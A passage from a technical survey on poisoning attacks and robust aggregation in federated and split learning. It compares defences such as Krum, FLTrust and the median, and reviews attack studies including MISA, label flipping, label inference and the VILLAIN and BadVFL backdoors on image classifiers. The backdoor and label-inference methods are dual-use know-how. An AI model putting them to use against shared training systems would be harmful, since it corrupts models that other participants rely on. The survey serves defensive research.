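The proofs assume that honest clients draw their examples from the same distribution and compute their gradients at the same weights, which the server has just sent to everyone. An honest majority also guarantees only that the median stays within the range of the honest values, and that range may include values with the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and malicious ones of −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that if the gradients are assumed only to have bounded covariance, the error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of weights.

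Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's whole update. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it gives client $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $g_i$, and it returns the update with the lowest score. In the example, $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so each client's score uses its two nearest neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, while −10 scores 239.81. Krum settles the tie by client number and returns 1.0.

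Restricting the score to near neighbours prevents two attackers from working together to get a malicious update selected. If the score used the distances to all clients, one attacker could send a distant vector that drags the centre of the group away, and the other could send that shifted centre and be selected. Krum's output is guaranteed to point in roughly the right direction on average if $n > 2f + 2$ and the honest gradients are independent estimates of the same true gradient that vary little compared with the true gradient's length. Multi-Krum, a popular extension, uses several low-scoring updates instead of one. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of such a guarantee for Multi-Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

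Attackers can still beat these rules in ordinary federated learning. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, report that an attack optimised against Krum can raise its error rate on a version of MNIST from 10% to 90%. They blame the lack of any trusted reference: as far as the server knows, every client could be malicious. Their method, FLTrust, gives the server its own small, clean training set of about 100 examples. Each round then goes as follows:

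1. The server trains the current model on its clean examples, just as a client would, and gets its own update $g_0$.
2. It gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score, $\max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$, which is 1 for the same direction as $g_0$ and 0 for a right angle or anything beyond.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

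If the server's update is $(1, 0)$, a client that sends the update $(3, 4)$ gets a score of 0.6, and the server shortens that update to $(0.6, 0.8)$. A client that sends $(-10, 0)$ gets a score of 0 and has no effect.

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. When 60% of clients were malicious and used an adaptive attack, Cao and colleagues measured an error rate of 4% on that version of MNIST, the same as plain averaging without an attack. Their theorem covers any number of malicious clients, but it assumes a strongly convex loss and clean examples from the same distribution as the clients' data. Its bound also grows with the square root of the number of weights per clean example. A ResNet-18 with 100 clean examples has about 112,000 weights per example, so for networks of this size the theorem guarantees very little, and the evidence for FLTrust comes from experiments.

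### Four assumptions

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust all need one vector from each client that describes changes from a common starting model. Each entry must mean the same thing for every client. The first three rules also need most of what they compare to come from honest clients. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, but it needs a server that can run the whole model on trusted data.

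| Form | One comparable vector per client | Common starting model | Majority taken over | Server can run whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Yes, the full update | Yes | Clients | Yes |
| Sequential, labels shared | Only the change to the top model in each turn | No | Turns | No |
| U-shaped | Only the change to the backbone in each turn | No | Turns | No |
| Vertical | No | No, bottom models are separate | Training examples | No |
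| SplitFed | Yes, in two parts | Bottom model yes, top model in version 1 only | Clients | Only if the two servers share their parts |

Federated learning doesn't always meet these assumptions either. Clients with unusual data weaken the assumption that honest updates estimate the same thing, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates. But the difficulties in split learning come from the training procedure, so they remain even when all clients have identical data.

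### Clients in a queue

Suppose a model has one weight, whose best value is 1 for every honest client. The weight starts at 0, and clients train it in turn. Each honest client moves it halfway from its current value to 1. The third client is an attacker.

| Turn | Client | Weight before | Weight after | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Honest | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
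| 3 | Attacker | 0.75 | −4 | −4.75 |
| 4 | Honest | −4 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 5 | Honest | −1.5 | −0.25 | +1.25 |

In a federated round, all four honest clients would start from 0 and send 0.5. In the queue, their updates range from 0.25 to 2.5, although they are all training towards the same model. Some of this spread would exist without an attack, since four honest clients in a row would send 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The attack widens it by enlarging the honest updates that come afterwards. A server that looked for unusually large updates might therefore flag client 4, an honest client whose update corrects the attack's damage.

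A bound for Krum shows how much the spread costs. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves, for a slight variant of Krum and any $f < n/2$, that the squared distance between its output and the honest mean is at most

$$6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n - 2f}\right)$$

times the variance of the honest updates. With five clients and one attacker, the factor is 8. In the first example the honest updates have a variance of 0.0125, so the output must lie within about 0.32 of their mean, 1.05. In the queue the variance is about 0.77, and the output only has to lie within about 2.5 of a mean of 1.125. The bound is still true, but it no longer rules out an update in the wrong direction. The honest mean has also lost its usual meaning, because it averages steps taken from four different places.

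The attacker's −4.75 is easy to spot here because there is only one weight and all honest clients move it upwards. This simple check doesn't work for real networks. Rieger and colleagues point out that neural network training is non-convex, so two clients with the same data may produce different updates if they start from different models. Honest updates can then differ in direction as well as size.

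Finding the attacker doesn't undo the attack, either. If the server identifies client 3 after the fifth turn and subtracts its update from the final weight, the result is $-0.25 + 4.75 = 4.5$. This is further from 1 than the poisoned model was, because clients 4 and 5 had already corrected part of the damage. The server would have to return to 0.75, the weight before client 3's turn, and discard the updates from clients 4 and 5, which were honest. A federated server can leave the bad update out of the average, since no other client in that round has trained on it.

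Rieger and colleagues list these two difficulties, non-comparable client models and sequential training, as the second and third challenges in defending split learning. They add that repeating the training after each detection is not a safe solution. An attacker might control a client that behaves well the first time and attacks during the repeat. A defence that always rejects the most unusual clients would also reject someone every time, even with no attackers, so the training would never finish. Their defence, SafeSplit, therefore checks the server's weights after each client's turn and can restore an earlier state before the next client starts.

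The operator could restore a common starting point by giving every client the same head, backbone and tail and combining the results afterwards. This would replace sequential training with something close to version 1 of SplitFed with a U-shaped model, and the server would need to keep a copy of the backbone for every client.

### A server that cannot run its own model

The remaining challenge on Rieger and colleagues' list is that the server has no access to the training data. A federated server doesn't either, but unlike a split learning server, it has the complete model. It can therefore collect some images of its own and measure the model's accuracy on them, or train on them as FLTrust does.

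A U-shaped split learning server can't run this test even with clean images. It may hold nearly all the weights, but it lacks the model's head and tail. Training its own head and tail wouldn't tell it how the backbone behaves with the clients' versions. In the sequential form with shared labels, the server lacks only the bottom model, but it still can't run the test. Rieger and colleagues note that the U-shaped server also can't use a federated defence that looks for malicious behaviour in the second-to-last layer, because it doesn't have the final layers.

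By design, *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) requires that no party has the whole model, since someone who did could use its weights to infer private data. This also means the server can't take a turn as an extra client with trusted data, because the previous client would have to give it the head and tail. An operator that accepts this loss of privacy can test the whole model. *ZORRO* instead makes clients inspect their own parts and prove cryptographically that they did so correctly. It describes the underlying problem as "partial observability" combined with non-comparable models.

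### Clients with different features

In vertical split learning the clients work in parallel, so there is no queue problem, but their activations are not comparable. Dou and colleagues give the example of two institutions, one with people's incomes and the other with their repayment records. Suppose that for the same borrower the first sends the activation $(4, 0)$ and the second sends $(-6, 2)$. This difference is not a sign of poisoning, because a person can have a high income and a poor repayment record. Even the sign of an entry can't be compared, because each client trains its own bottom model and the top model learns separately what each client's numbers mean.

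If two federated clients with equal weight swap updates, the average stays the same, but if two institutions in split learning swap activations, one derived from incomes and the other from repayment records, the top model processes incomes as repayment records and its predictions become meaningless. A median across clients treats their activations as interchangeable, and so would discard useful information as if it were an error.

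A vertical system can still combine activations with a median. Dou and colleagues tested the median, average, maximum and minimum on CIFAR-10, with each client holding a different part of every image. With the median and their own defence running, accuracy was between 81% and 85% under five attacks. This works because the clients' bottom models train with the median in place and adapt to it, as they would to any other layer. The median's guarantee doesn't carry over, however, because the honest clients are still not estimating a common value.

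Defences for the vertical form can instead compare training examples. Dou and colleagues' defence, SecureSplit, takes a coordinate-wise median over the transformed activations of all examples and removes those too far from it. It therefore assumes that most examples are clean, rather than that most clients are honest. This assumption holds by a wide margin in Dou and colleagues' default setting, where the attacker poisons 1% of the examples, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

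But this is a different kind of assumption from the one in federated learning, where an attacker with 20% of the clients can't produce more than 20% of the updates. A malicious vertical client holds part of every record, so the protocol lets it alter its activations for all of them. Dou and colleagues argue that it won't, because poisoning most of the data would expose the attack or damage the model. That is reasonable for an attacker planting a backdoor, which has to stay hidden, but less so for one who only wants to ruin the model.

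Honest examples also differ from one another because they show different things, such as a ship or a cat, and more clients can add to this variety. *ProtoGuard-SL* reports that conventional defences got worse as the number of clients rose from two to eight with the malicious proportion held fixed, and attributes this to more varied activations. Dou and colleagues found that all methods generally improved over the same range. The results may differ because Dou and colleagues' default setting has a single attacker, whose share of the combined activation would shrink as clients join.

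### What SplitFed restores

SplitFed brings back much of what the queue takes away. All clients start a round from the same bottom model, so the fed server can compare their updated versions as a federated server would. Clients never send an update for the top model, but Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *MISA*, describe how the main server can compute one for each of them. From client $k$'s activations $A_k$ and labels $Y_k$, it calculates the gradient

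$$\nabla_{w^T}\, \ell(w^T; A_k, Y_k)$$

at the same top-model weights $w^T$ for every client. It can then take the median of these gradients or run Krum on them.

This also works in version 1 of SplitFed, where the clients' separate top models are identical at the start of a round. Version 2 has a single top model, so the clients queue at the server again, and a defence that works in version 1 may have nothing it can compare.

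The lack of complete client updates need not hinder the median or the trimmed mean, although Xie and Lyu blame it for the weakness of federated defences in SplitFed. Both methods treat each weight separately, so applying them to the bottom and top models in two places gives the same result as applying them to the whole model, provided the underlying updates are the same.

The argument is stronger for Krum, because its distances add up over all the weights. Suppose two honest clients have squared distances from a typical update of 5 in the bottom model and 1 in the top model, or the reverse, while an attacker has 4 in both. The attacker is the most distant client overall, at 8 against 6, but in each half an honest client is farther away. Running Krum separately on each half may also select the bottom model of one client and the top-model gradient of another, which never trained together. FLTrust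 loses the most, because the main server can't turn its clean images into activations without the bottom model. A company that runs both servers could combine the halves and use FLTrust, but it would then hold the whole model.

According to *TOFD* (2026), most existing defences for SplitFed are adapted from federated ones. The analysis above suggests that adapting federated defences is a sensible starting point for version 1 but much harder to justify for the sequential and vertical forms.

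### Clipping and noise need no comparison

Some federated defences work on one update at a time instead of comparing clients. Clipping caps the length of each update, and noise adds small random numbers to the weights to drown out subtle manipulation. Rieger and colleagues could therefore test both in U-shaped split learning without changes, but they had to adapt Krum and another federated defence.

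In the queue example, suppose the server limits every update to a size of 1. The attacker can then lower the weight from 0.75 only to −0.25, and the next two honest clients raise it to 0.375 and then 0.6875. Without the limit, the weight would be −0.25 after the fifth turn. The server can apply this limit without a common starting model, an honest majority or test data.

The clipping needed a sensible limit. A limit of 0.1 would have restricted the attacker much more, but it would also have cut the first honest client's step from 0.5 to 0.1. The right limit changes during training, and in a queue it also depends on what the previous client did. The server also cannot clip the head and tail, because it never sees them. A backdoor may not need a large change, and in Rieger and colleagues' experiments neither clipping nor noise was enough to stop one.

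## Experiments that move federated attacks into split training

The first experiments on poisoning in SplitFed suggested that splitting the model makes attacks much less harmful. In 2022, Khan and colleagues took an attack designed for federated learning, ran it in both systems, and reported that the accuracy drop was five times smaller in SplitFed. That figure is roughly right when the model is cut near the input and the attackers tamper only with weights, but most of the advantage disappears when the cut is deeper.

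### The fivefold claim

Khan and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and VGG11, on CIFAR-10 with IID data. They also trained a small network of their own on FEMNIST, a set of about 805,000 handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer. FEMNIST has roughly 3,500 clients, and 100 of them took part in each round. For each network, the researchers tried three cuts and compared the results with federated training.

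The attack, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had published for federated learning a year earlier, shifts every weight by a multiple of the spread among honest clients:

$$g_{\text{mal}} = \mu - \gamma\,\sigma.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for that weight. The attackers choose $\gamma$ to push the combined update as far as possible from the honest average. They need to know the honest updates and the server's aggregation rule, so Khan and colleagues treat the results as a worst case.

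Attackers can do damage even if the server discards everything they send. Suppose 80 honest updates to one weight follow a bell curve, and 20 attackers all send lower values. A trimmed mean that drops the 20 lowest and 20 highest values removes everything the attackers sent, but it also removes the 20 highest honest values. The average of the remaining 60 is about 0.42 standard deviations below the honest average. The median shifts by only about 0.32 standard deviations, to a point between the 30th and 31st lowest honest values. Both shifts are small, but the attackers can repeat them for every weight in every round.

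The table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points. The numbers in brackets are the federated drop divided by the SplitFed drop.

| Network and rule | Federated | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 49.3 | 9.05 (5.4) | 29.39 (1.7) | 41.42 (1.2) |
| AlexNet, median | 29.19 | 7.42 (3.9) | 26.34 (1.1) | 29.1 (1.0) |
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 47 | 14.68 (3.2) | 40.93 (1.1) | 46 (1.0) |
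| VGG11, median | 39.5 | 6.81 (5.8) | 36.92 (1.1) | 39.5 (1.0) |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 18 | 0 | 2.3 (7.8) | 8 (2.3) |
| FEMNIST, median | 8 | 0 | 1.6 (5.0) | 5.2 (1.5) |

On CIFAR-10, the ratios at the shallow cut range from 3.2 to 5.8 and average 4.6, so "fivefold" describes them fairly. At the middle cut no ratio is above 1.7, and at the deep cut the two systems are nearly equal. Khan and colleagues fixed the random seed and report a single figure for each setting, so a difference as small as 46 versus 47 points may be due to chance.

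One of the large ratios may even be too small. The attack reduced the accuracy of federated AlexNet under the trimmed mean from 62.4% to 13.1%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A stronger attack could hardly have increased this drop, but it might or might not have increased the SplitFed drop. Ratios of accuracy drops are therefore a crude way to compare two systems when one is already close to guessing.

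The FEMNIST results favour SplitFed more, but they are harder to interpret. Even without an attack, the SplitFed models reached 84% accuracy or more, while the federated model reached 81% with the trimmed mean and 75% with the median. Khan and colleagues also had to weaken the attack for this dataset. Accuracy fell below 10% when they poisoned every round at the original learning rate, so they reduced the learning rate tenfold and began poisoning only after several clean rounds.

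SplitFed was still vulnerable at moderate shares of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, accuracy began to fall when 2% of clients were malicious and fell sharply at 10%. At 30%, AlexNet with the middle cut did no better than guessing. But the damage grew more slowly than in federated learning. With the trimmed mean, raising the malicious share from 10% to 15% increased AlexNet's accuracy drop by 11 points in federated learning and by 4 points in SplitFed.

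### Does the number of weights explain the difference?

Khan and colleagues explain their results by dimensionality, meaning the number of weights an attacker can change. Shifts too small to look suspicious in any one weight can add up to a large change over millions of weights. If an attacker moves each of $d$ weights by a distance $s$, the whole model moves by $s\sqrt{d}$. Moving 100 weights by 0.01 each gives a total distance of 0.1, while moving a million weights by the same amount gives 10. A SplitFed client holds fewer weights than a federated client, so a malicious one can make a smaller total change without looking suspicious.

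As a rough check of this argument, the table compares the number of convolutional weights that a client holds at each cut of a standard VGG11 with the 9.2 million in the whole network. The comparison assumes that the attacker can shift every weight by the same amount.

| Cut | Client's convolutional weights | Share of all | Federated distance ÷ SplitFed distance | Federated drop ÷ SplitFed drop, trimmed mean |
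|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 75,648 | 0.8% | 11 | 3.2 |
| Middle | 960,896 | 10% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Deep | 4,500,864 | 49% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Dimensionality predicts the order of the effects correctly, but not their size. At the middle cut, a client holds about a tenth of the convolutional weights, yet the attack did 87% as much damage as in federated learning. One likely reason is that every later layer depends on the output of the early layers, which are in the bottom model. A bad change there can spoil the whole network even if the server's layers are intact.

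A bigger problem with the comparison is that the SplitFed attackers corrupted only the bottom models they sent to the fed server, although they could also have changed the activations and labels they sent to the main server. The federated attackers could corrupt every layer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest poisoned activations for future work.

The two systems also trained differently. Khan and colleagues used one top model for all clients and left out version 1 of SplitFed, which matches federated averaging when everyone is honest. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from how the server trained its layers rather than how much of the model the attackers held.

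### Poisoning both halves of the model

Wan and colleagues challenged the fivefold claim in 2023 with an attack called MISA, which corrupts the activations and the bottom models together. The malicious clients push their activations towards the edge of the normal range for each class, so that the main server trains the top model on misleading inputs that do not look extreme. They also shift their bottom models as far as they can without standing out more than the most unusual honest client. The name is short for "misalignment", because the attack is meant to make the top and bottom models incompatible.

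Unlike the attackers in Khan and colleagues' study, attackers using MISA don't need to know the server's aggregation rule. But MISA compares the malicious bottom model with the honest ones, so attackers who can't see the honest models would have to estimate them, perhaps from the clients they control.

Wan and colleagues tested MISA on CIFAR-10, with the data split moderately unevenly among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They used a small VGG-like network with five convolutional layers and cut it at the third. The servers applied the same robust rule to the bottom models and to the gradients for the top model, whereas Khan and colleagues had protected only the bottom models. The table shows how much MISA and four other attacks reduced accuracy, and its last row gives the accuracy of the unattacked model.

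| Attack | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISA | 37.86 | 32.97 | 15.19 |
| Khan and colleagues' attack | 30.78 | 27.77 | 42.13 |
| Reversed updates | 12.26 | 16.27 | 4.98 |
| Label flipping | 7.03 | 7.06 | 6.87 |
| Random noise | 1.24 | 1.27 | 5.31 |
| Accuracy without attack | 72.79 | 73.78 | 52.13 |

MISA did the most damage under the median and the trimmed mean, beating the earlier attack by 7.1 and 5.2 points. Under Krum it did much less damage than the earlier attack, which reduced accuracy to exactly 10%, the level of random guessing. Wan and colleagues consider it unrealistic that the earlier attack needs to know which rule the server uses. But operators tend to choose from a few well-known rules, so an attacker might guess correctly, and operators shouldn't rely on keeping the choice secret.

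After MISA, accuracy was highest with the trimmed mean, at 40.8%, compared with 36.9% with Krum and 34.9% with the median. Krum's accuracy drop was half as large as the trimmed mean's, mainly because its accuracy was 20 points lower to begin with.

Wan and colleagues describe the two parts of MISA as reinforcing each other, so that together they do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. They tested this by running each part alone:

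| Rule | Activations only | Bottom models only | Sum of the two | Both together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 5.90 | 4.82 | 10.72 | 15.19 | +4.47 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.57 | 29.96 | 34.53 | 32.97 | −1.56 |
| Median | 5.56 | 22.66 | 28.22 | 37.86 | +9.64 |

The combined drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops under Krum and the median, but slightly smaller under the trimmed mean. Wan and colleagues therefore say that the parts "usually" reinforce each other, though three cases are few for a general claim. Adding up accuracy drops is also a rough test, because a model's accuracy needn't fall in proportion to the amount of poisoning.

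Corrupting the activations alone caused a drop of only about 5 points under any of the three rules. Corrupting the bottom models caused most of the drop under the median and the trimmed mean, so the results partly support Khan and colleagues' focus on weights. Under the median, MISA's attack on the bottom models caused a drop of 22.66 points, compared with 30.78 for Khan and colleagues' attack. An attacker who knew the rule could add poisoned activations to the stronger weight attack, but Wan and colleagues don't report results for this combination.

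The experiments confirm that every attack does more damage as the cut moves deeper through the first four convolutional layers and the client's part of the model grows, though the size of the increase varies. MISA did the most damage at every cut. Across shares of malicious clients from 5% to 25%, it reduced accuracy by an average of about 5 points more than Khan and colleagues' attack.

The two studies disagree about the effect of uneven data. Khan and colleagues conclude that attacks are stronger on IID data, but they compared CIFAR-10 with FEMNIST, where they had used a different network and a weakened attack. Wan and colleagues found that all the attacks did less damage when the clients' data were more alike, although MISA still reduced accuracy by about 20 points when the distributions were nearly identical. Their result is more convincing because they changed only the distribution of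 CIFAR-10. It also fits how the attacks work, since malicious updates are harder to distinguish from honest ones when the honest ones differ widely.

Wan and colleagues' results show that SplitFed can suffer large accuracy drops even when the servers protect both halves of the model. But they did not run MISA or an equivalent attack in federated learning, so their results don't give a corrected version of the fivefold ratio. Comparing their 37.86-point drop with the 39.5-point drop in Khan and colleagues' federated VGG11 wouldn't give one either, because the networks and data distributions are different.

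### False labels

Label flipping takes much less skill than either weight attack, because the attacker only changes the labels on its own training examples. In *Data Poisoning Attack by Label Flipping on SplitFed Learning*, Gajbhiye, Singh and Gupta (2023) found that an attack by 10% of clients could drastically reduce accuracy. Untargeted flipping did more damage than targeted flipping. Against targeted attacks, version 1 of SplitFed, which averages separate top models, was usually more robust than version 2.

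Averaging might explain that difference, because it makes the order of the clients irrelevant in version 1. In version 2, the clients take turns training a single top model, so a malicious client late in the order can undo some of what the honest clients contributed. Khan and colleagues used a single top model in their experiments, which is the arrangement that label flipping usually harms more.

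Shabbir and colleagues quote an earlier study's results for label flipping on CIFAR-10. Class recall, the share of a class's images that the model identifies correctly, fell by 12.58% with 10% malicious clients and by up to 47.31% with 50% malicious clients.

*Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning* (Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, 2025) compared three ways of choosing false labels. In the untargeted attack, malicious clients gave all their examples the same label. In the targeted attack, they relabelled one class as another. In the distance-based attack, they also relabelled one class, but took the new label from the training example least similar to the original image. The study used ten clients for MNIST and five for 26,490 heartbeats from electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings, which the model sorted into five types. It used plain averaging rather than a robust rule.

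Zahir-Ismail and Shukla report the accuracy drop as a percentage of the original accuracy, so a fall from 88.87% to 33.87% appears as 61.89%. The table below uses percentage points, which makes that fall 55 points.

| Data and cut | Accuracy without attack | Malicious clients | Untargeted | Targeted | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shallower | 96.46 | 20% | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
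| MNIST, shallower | 96.46 | 40% | 6.60 | 5.11 | 5.69 |
| MNIST, deeper | 96.54 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, deeper | 96.54 | 40% | 10.48 | 5.96 | 7.98 |
| ECG, shallower | 88.87 | 20% | 1.88 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ECG, shallower | 88.87 | 40% | 55.00 | 5.68 | 12.20 |
| ECG, deeper | 88.89 | 20% | 13.89 | 1.47 | 9.12 |
| ECG, deeper | 88.89 | 40% | 62.39 | 6.27 | 13.43 |

Untargeted flipping did the most damage in seven of the eight settings, which supports Gajbhiye and colleagues' finding. The damage depended heavily on the data. With 20% malicious clients, the MNIST model lost less than 2 points under every attack, while the ECG model lost up to 13.89 points. The ECG experiment had only five clients, so 20% means one attacker and 40% means two.

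Overall accuracy can hide the harm from a targeted attack. The 2023 preprint of the study, *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, gives results for each class. On MNIST with the shallower cut, targeted flipping reduced the model's precision for the digit 1 from 0.98 to 0.61, meaning that about four in ten of the images it labelled as 1 were other digits. The distance-based attack reduced that precision to 0.43. In the ECG experiment, untargeted flipping made the model assign most heartbeats to one class, and only about a tenth of those assignments were correct.

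All twelve comparisons in the table show a larger drop at the deeper cut. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, like Khan and colleagues, explain this by saying that a client with more layers has more room to attack. This makes sense for weight poisoning but not for label flipping, because label-flipping attackers never alter their weights directly. A client that flips its labels and then follows the protocol is mathematically the same as an honest client with bad data, so Dachille and colleagues' result that version 1 matches federated averaging at any cut still applies. The cut should therefore make no difference in version 1, and splitting the model should offer no protection from label flipping.

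Zahir-Ismail and Shukla describe a main server that combines the clients' contributions into one top model, which sounds like version 1. Their results may therefore reflect chance or implementation details, such as the order in which the server processed the activations. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since Wan and colleagues also found that label flipping did more damage at deeper cuts. The link between cut depth and damage is much better established for weight poisoning, where it has a plausible mechanism and is supported by a direct comparison with federated learning.

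### Poisoned activations, alone and in combination

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, studied a wider range of combinations on four datasets. They poisoned inputs, weights, labels and activations, and also combined activation poisoning with each of the other three. Most of the attacks either disrupted a model that had already finished learning or kept reducing its accuracy after the attackers stopped. These included weight poisoning, activation and weight poisoning together, and activation and label poisoning together.

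Removing a malicious client may not be enough, because honest training may not repair the model afterwards. Wu and colleagues found that changing the number of clients, the size of the cut layer's output or the type of split could make SplitFed more robust. Well-chosen federated defences and their own filter for malicious activations also helped, but removing the effects of poisoning entirely remained difficult.

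*TOFD* (2026) provides newer figures for separate and combined attacks. The experiments used MNIST and a ResNet-18 split between 100 clients and a server, with 20% of the clients malicious. These are the accuracy drops when the clients' data were evenly distributed:

| Rule | Weights only | Activations only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77.02 | 3.71 | 29.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 57.51 | 3.23 | 30.14 |
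| Median | 2.97 | 17.18 | 17.57 |
| Krum | 2.09 | 16.01 | 9.63 |

Poisoned activations did little damage under plain averaging, as in Xie and Lyu's experiment with ten clients. The median and Krum stopped most of the weight attack but made the activation attack worse. An operator who chose a rule after testing only weight poisoning would therefore miss a serious weakness. With uneven data, the drop from poisoned activations under plain averaging rose from 3.71 to 18.68 points.

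The two attacks did not reinforce each other under any of these rules. With the plain average and the trimmed mean, adding poisoned activations even reduced the damage from poisoned weights, for reasons that are unclear. Some other combinations behaved more like MISA. Under plain averaging, false labels caused a drop of 35.56 points alone and 52.57 points together with poisoned activations, about 13 points more than the sum of the separate drops. The perturbations in *TOFD* are simpler than those in MISA, where the attackers adjust both parts to look normal, so the conflicting results don't refute Wan and colleagues' findings. They suggest that whether attacks reinforce each other depends on the attacks, the data and the aggregation rule, and that reinforcement is not a general property of split models.

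Later work has confirmed that attackers can harm SplitFed through activations and labels as well as weights, and that deeper cuts generally make attacks more damaging. The fivefold advantage remains unconfirmed because Wan and colleagues, Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, and *TOFD* all measured attacks in SplitFed without running them in federated learning under the same conditions.

No study has yet compared federated learning and SplitFed with attackers who use everything they control in each. Such a comparison would need the same network, data and malicious clients in federated learning and both versions of SplitFed, with robust rules protecting all the layers. The attackers would corrupt full updates in federated learning, and bottom models, activations and labels in SplitFed. The comparison would also need several cut points and repeated runs, because existing results vary greatly with cut depth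 and mostly lack a measure of chance variation. Its results would apply only to SplitFed, not to sequential, U-shaped or vertical split learning.

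## Attacks made for split learning

Apart from MISA, the weight and label attacks that researchers tested on SplitFed came from federated learning. Other attacks exploit the way split learning works. In vertical split learning, a malicious client has to infer labels before it can plant a backdoor. In U-shaped split learning, a client controls both the labels and the loss, but training by later clients may remove its backdoor. A malicious server can change its own layers directly but can influence the client's layers only indirectly.

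### Guessing the labels

Suppose a bank and an online shop train a model to predict who will repay a loan. The bank runs the server and holds the labels, and the shop supplies activations computed from purchase records. A malicious shop wants the model to predict repayment for anyone whose activations contain its trigger. The shop needs to know which customers repaid, so that it can add the trigger only to their activations during training and make it a reliable sign of repayment. If it added the trigger to random customers, the trigger would appear with those who repaid and those who didn't in the usual proportions, and the top model would learn nothing from it.

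Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* that a client can infer training labels it was not given. During training, the client's bottom model learns to produce activations that separate the classes. The attacker adds a small classifier on top and trains the combined model on a few examples whose labels it knows and many whose labels it doesn't. In a CIFAR-10 test, two clients each held half of every image, and the attacker knew 40 labels. It correctly inferred 80.2% of the 50,000 training labels. With the same 40 labels but an untrained bottom model, it got only 17.0% right, so most of its success came from what the bottom model had learned from the server's gradients.

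This attack is not poisoning, because the client follows the protocol throughout. The client also gets the labels only after training, which is too late to plant a backdoor. In an active version, the client takes larger training steps so that the top model relies more on its activations. The server can't see the size of these steps. The larger steps raised the share of correct labels to 84.8% and lowered the shared model's accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%.

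*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) infers labels during training and needs only one known example of the target class. The first time a record appears in a batch, the attacker sends its real activations and notes the length of the gradient that the server returns. The next time, the attacker sends activations from the known example instead. The gradient stays small if the record belongs to the target class, because the substitute still fits the label, but grows with the loss if the record belongs to another class. For example, a gradient length that goes from 0.02 to 0.03 after the swap suggests a match, while a jump to 0.8 suggests a different class.

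On CIFAR-10, 96.1% of the records that VILLAIN picked out belonged to the target class. The swaps leave evidence because the server receives identical activations for different records. Bai and colleagues report that small random changes to the substitutes prevent an exact match.

### Attaching the trigger

Once the malicious client in VILLAIN has found some target-class records, it adds a fixed pattern to the activation entries that vary most between records, where the change is harder to notice. The labels remain correct. After training, the client adds the same pattern to the activations of any record it wants the model to misclassify.

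A finished federated model can run without the attacker, so someone has to add the trigger to the input. A malicious client in a vertical system can supply the trigger directly, but only while it remains part of that system.

*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) puts the trigger in the client's part of the image. The attacker chooses a source class and a target class, such as aeroplanes and cars, and alters some car images until their activations resemble those of aeroplanes with the trigger. The server trains on these activations with the correct label, "car", and learns to associate similar activations with cars. It then classifies an aeroplane with the trigger as a car.

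BadVFL has to divide the training time between inferring labels and poisoning. In a run of 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, switching to poisoning after round 60 gave an attack success rate of 85%. Switching after round 10 gave 35%, because the inferred labels were still poor. Switching after round 90 gave 37%, because the top model had too little time left to learn the backdoor.

*Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He et al., 2023) describes a cruder method. The client replaces the real activations of a very small number of target-class records with a trigger vector. The top model learns to predict the target class whenever it receives that vector, regardless of the other party's features.

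| Attack | What the attacker knows | What it changes | Share poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, passive | 40 labelled images | Nothing | None | 80.2% of training labels inferred |
| Fu and colleagues, active | 40 labelled images | Its own training steps | None | 84.8% of training labels inferred |
| VILLAIN | One target-class example | Activations | 1% of all examples | 98.7% attack success |
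| BadVFL | 40 labelled images | Images | 10% of the target class | 85% attack success |
| He and colleagues | Some target-class records | Activations | "Very small number" of target-class records | Up to 94% attack success |

All the results are for CIFAR-10 except the last, which is the best across four datasets.

VILLAIN and BadVFL both poison 500 CIFAR-10 images. Their poisoned shares differ by a factor of ten because one is a share of the whole training set of 50,000 images and the other is a share of a single class of 5,000. BadVFL still reached 61% when it poisoned only 50 images.

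The success rates are harder to compare. VILLAIN's trigger is meant to work on records from any class, while BadVFL's works on one source class. Naseri and colleagues raised BadVFL's rate to 89% by choosing the two classes with the most similar activations, dogs and cats. Even a clean model confuses some dogs with cats, so part of that 89% may not be due to the backdoor.

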